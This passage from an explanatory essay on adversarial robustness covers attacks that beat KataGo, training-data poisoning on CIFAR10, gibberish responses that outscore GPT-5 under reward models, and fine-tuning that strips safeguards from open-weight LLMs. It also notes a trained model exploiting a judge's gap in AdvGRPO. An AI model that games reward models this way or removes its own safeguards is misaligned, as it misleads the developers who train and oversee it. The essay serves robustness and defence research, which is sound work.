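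An attacker that starts with random play loses almost every game, so it might learn little from the results alone. Wang and colleagues first trained their attacker against older versions of KataGo that did little or no search, and moved it to a harder opponent once it won often enough. The attacker also learned from lost games because it had extra training targets, such as predicting who would control each point on the board.

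The first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under computer Go rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it used 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked this attack with a rule against early passing, then trained a second attacker.

The second attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. This "cyclic" attack won more than 97% of games even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. KataGo still lost 72% of games when its search used 10 million visits per move (roughly the number of positions it examines before moving).

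The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals. Researchers had expected such cycles to become rare as play improved. KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it had almost never faced an opponent that played this badly in general but exploited this particular mistake.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developer had already introduced the first in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions typical of the cyclic attack, a share later raised to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker.

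The second defence was repeated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved version. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general ability. For the third defence, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

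New attackers beat all three. The table gives the attacker's total training compute as a percentage of the program's.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Attacker's compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic attacker | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New non-cyclic attacker | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New cyclic attacker | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
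| KataGo after nine rounds | Final attacker from the series | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New attacker from an early starting point | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Original attacker, trained further | 467% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

512 visits is well above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues give as the threshold for superhuman play. The non-cyclic attacker found a completely different mistake. It got KataGo to give away two stones and then be unable to recapture, because recapturing would have broken the rule against repeating an earlier position.

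The result of the nine rounds is especially important for judging other systems because the training had looked healthy. With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier attackers, while later attackers beat the earlier defenders. DACE and GPT-Red showed the same pattern when their developers tested saved versions against one another. In Go, this pattern didn't mean that the defender could withstand an attacker from outside the series.

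Repeated training did make attacks harder. The new attacker at the bottom of the KataGo results started from a version of the cyclic attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic strategy. It won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, compared with 97% for the original attacker against the undefended KataGo. Another new attacker, which started from the finished cyclic attacker, won 91% at 512 visits but also failed when KataGo searched more. Only the final attacker from the series remained effective at high visits, and it took five times as much compute as the one that started from the early version.

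The attackers' compute looks misleadingly small as a share of the program's total. KataGo had taken 28,296 GPU-days after nine rounds, but 21,681 of these went into the original program, which its developer hadn't designed for robustness. The nine rounds of defence added about 6,600. The new attacker from the early starting point won after 1,401 GPU-days of training, about a fifth of the defence's compute. The final attacker of the series also won, but it took 7,337 GPU-days, slightly more than the defence.

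The training also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. When both programs had 4,096 visits per move, the undefended KataGo beat the defended one in 66% of games.

All the attackers in the nine rounds used cyclic attacks, which differed in the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. People find these differences minor, and an amateur can defend against all of the attacks. The trained network seems to have learned to handle the particular rings it had encountered in training, rather than the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured.

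Changing the network didn't solve the problem either. The vision transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days, which is why the percentage in the table is as high as 467%. Most of the attacker's compute went into learning to beat the original KataGo, and the additional training took about 410 GPU-days. The original attacker, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the problem, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little reason to explore unusual positions.

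A mixed network may help more. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) alternates convolutional and transformer layers. In 24 games from the original cyclic attack, its measure of how likely the attack was to succeed fell from 70.4% to 23.9%. But the attacker in those games had learned to beat KataGo, so the result shows only that the new network recognises the old attack better. KataGo's own later versions could do that too, and they still lost to attackers trained against them. These games don't show whether the mixed network would also lose to an attacker trained against it.

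### Training data: thinking about what the opponent will do

An attacker can also tamper with a model's training data. In *Recursive Reasoning-Based Training-Time Adversarial Machine Learning*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker that slightly alters every training image so that the trained model will do badly on clean ones. The defender can't see the original images, but can alter the attacked ones again before the model trains on them. The defender also has a set of clean images for checking the model's progress.

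Let $g_{\text{val}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the clean images, and $g(x)$ the gradient from an altered training image $x$. A training step of size $\eta$ changes the loss on the clean images by approximately

$$-\eta\; g_{\text{val}}^{\top}\,g(x).$$

The attacker alters $x$ to maximize this number, so that a step that should improve the model makes it worse. The defender then tries to minimize the number.

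"Reasoning" here means working out what the opponent will do, up to a certain depth, rather than planning in text. A level-0 player does nothing, a level-1 player responds as well as it can to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player to a level-1 opponent, and so on. Chen and colleagues tie the level to computing power by letting a level-$k$ player use derivatives up to order $k$, since the computation required grows rapidly with the order. In a simple linear-regression game, the two sides reached a Nash equilibrium at level 2.

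The next table gives the finished model's accuracy on clean CIFAR10 pictures.

| | No defence | Level-1 defence | Level-4 defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 73.8% | 71.1% | 75.4% |
| Level-1 attack | 17.1% | 55.3% | 56.3% |
| Level-4 attack | 12.8% | 48.6% | 55.3% |

The level-1 defence recovers most of the lost accuracy, but deeper reasoning adds little. Going from a level-1 to a level-4 defence raises accuracy by one point against a level-1 attack and by about seven against a level-4 attack. A level-4 attack lowers the level-1 defence's accuracy by about seven points more than a level-1 attack does. The defence also holds up against some other kinds of attack. For example, the defended model reached 67.3% accuracy against an attack that uses evolutionary search instead of gradients.

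Much of the protection may come from the 5,000 clean images. Chen and colleagues found that a model trained only on these images, with a standard method for creating variations of them, reached 51.8%. The best defence used the altered data as well, and reached 56.7% against a level-1 attack and 54.5% against a level-4 attack. A developer who threw away the suspect data would therefore lose only three to five percentage points.

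### Reward models: what a fluent attacker misses

A reward model predicts how much people would like a response, and developers use its scores to train language models. If it gives high scores to bad responses, the language model can learn to produce them. Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker, which wrote in ordinary language, to find such responses, using cases where the target model's score was high and other reward models' scores differed from it.

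Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed that limit in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker, but scrambled its output in a fixed way before the reward model scored it. The attacker learned only from those scores. Its responses were repetitive fragments that no reader would mistake for an answer.

The main target ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It gave GPT-5's answers to the test prompts an average score of 17.5. With one kind of scrambling, the attacker's responses averaged 33.6 and outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt 97.6% of the time. With another, they averaged 43.8 and outscored it 100% of the time. On a second reward model, the rates were 97.9% and 92.9%, respectively.

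Gibberish generally scores poorly under the reward model. Random tokens averaged −3.4 and never beat GPT-5's answer. The attacker that eventually succeeded every time averaged −18.2 before training and succeeded about 1% of the time. It could improve because every response received a numerical score, which distinguished near misses from bad failures.

Zhang and colleagues also found that, with one kind of scrambling, the high scores depended on the length of the response. When they cut the responses short at various points, every version of up to 1,792 tokens scored below GPT-5's average. At the full 2,048 tokens, the score jumped from about 7 to more than 30. A developer who tested only shorter responses would have missed the weakness.

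A fluent attacker could probably search for a very long time without finding these responses. Such an attacker can still be useful, since AdvGame leaves unreadable attacks to filters by design. But a reward model trained only on fluent attacks may still have severe weaknesses elsewhere.

Ordinary training may not often run into them, because it usually penalises a language model for moving far from its original way of writing. Zhang and colleagues switched that penalty off. The danger is greater for systems that train an attacker and defender on a judge's scores for a long time. AdvGRPO's developers closed one such gap, after a model had found it, by adding a rule against non-Latin letters in replies to English requests.

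Zhang and colleagues propose adversarial training on the attacks they found, but they didn't train a defence. The experience with Go suggests testing any such defence against a new attacker, preferably one with a different kind of scrambling.

### Open-weight models: an attacker that changes the defender

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further, which can remove its safeguards. An attacker can then alter the defender itself instead of looking for an input that gets past it.

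In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues used adversarial training to try to make a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning by an attacker. They repeatedly simulated the attacker's fine-tuning and adjusted the original weights to withstand it. In their tests, the safeguards lasted through hundreds of fine-tuning steps, much longer than ordinary safeguards did.

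The simulated attacker could take only a limited number of steps, because the developer has to run all of them at every update of the defence. A real attacker doesn't have to repeat its training at every update, so it can train for longer. It can also use different data or settings and keep the most successful result.

Qi and colleagues (2024) examined such defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the test procedure could make safeguards that had looked durable fail. They concluded that developers should limit their claims to precisely defined attackers. Making tampering harder helps only until one attacker succeeds, because that attacker can give the altered weights to everyone else.

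### Which conditions seem to matter

Success is clearly defined in Go, but defenders there still failed against new attackers, so a clear definition of success is not enough to make a defender robust. Being very capable is not enough either.

The biggest difference between images and Go is how much compute it takes to find a strong new attack. Mądry's classifier trained on a new attack for every picture at every training step, and each attack took only seven gradient steps against the current weights. The attack used in training was also close to the one used in testing. KataGo was trained against nine attackers in nine rounds. Finding those attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defender on them, which Tseng and colleagues identify as the bottleneck. The compute needed to find attacks also limits the simulated attacker for open-weight models.

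The defender also has to generalise from the attacks it trains on. On images this works fairly well when the permitted changes are small, although about half of the attacks within those limits still succeeded in Jiang and colleagues' CIFAR10 tests. KataGo didn't learn what the attacks it faced had in common, even though people consider them nearly identical. If a defender generalises this poorly, generating attacks more efficiently will help only if the attacks are also varied.

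Finally, the range of attacks allowed has to match the threat. Too narrow a range misses attacks such as the gibberish that fooled the reward models, while too wide a range may let the attacker win in ways that have nothing to do with the defender, as in the coin-collecting game.

These settings differ in many ways, so we can't tell from comparing them which condition matters most. Language-model attackers share features with attackers in both the image and Go settings. Training them takes a lot of compute, but once trained they can write thousands of new attacks with little more, though many of these attacks are variations on the same few ideas.
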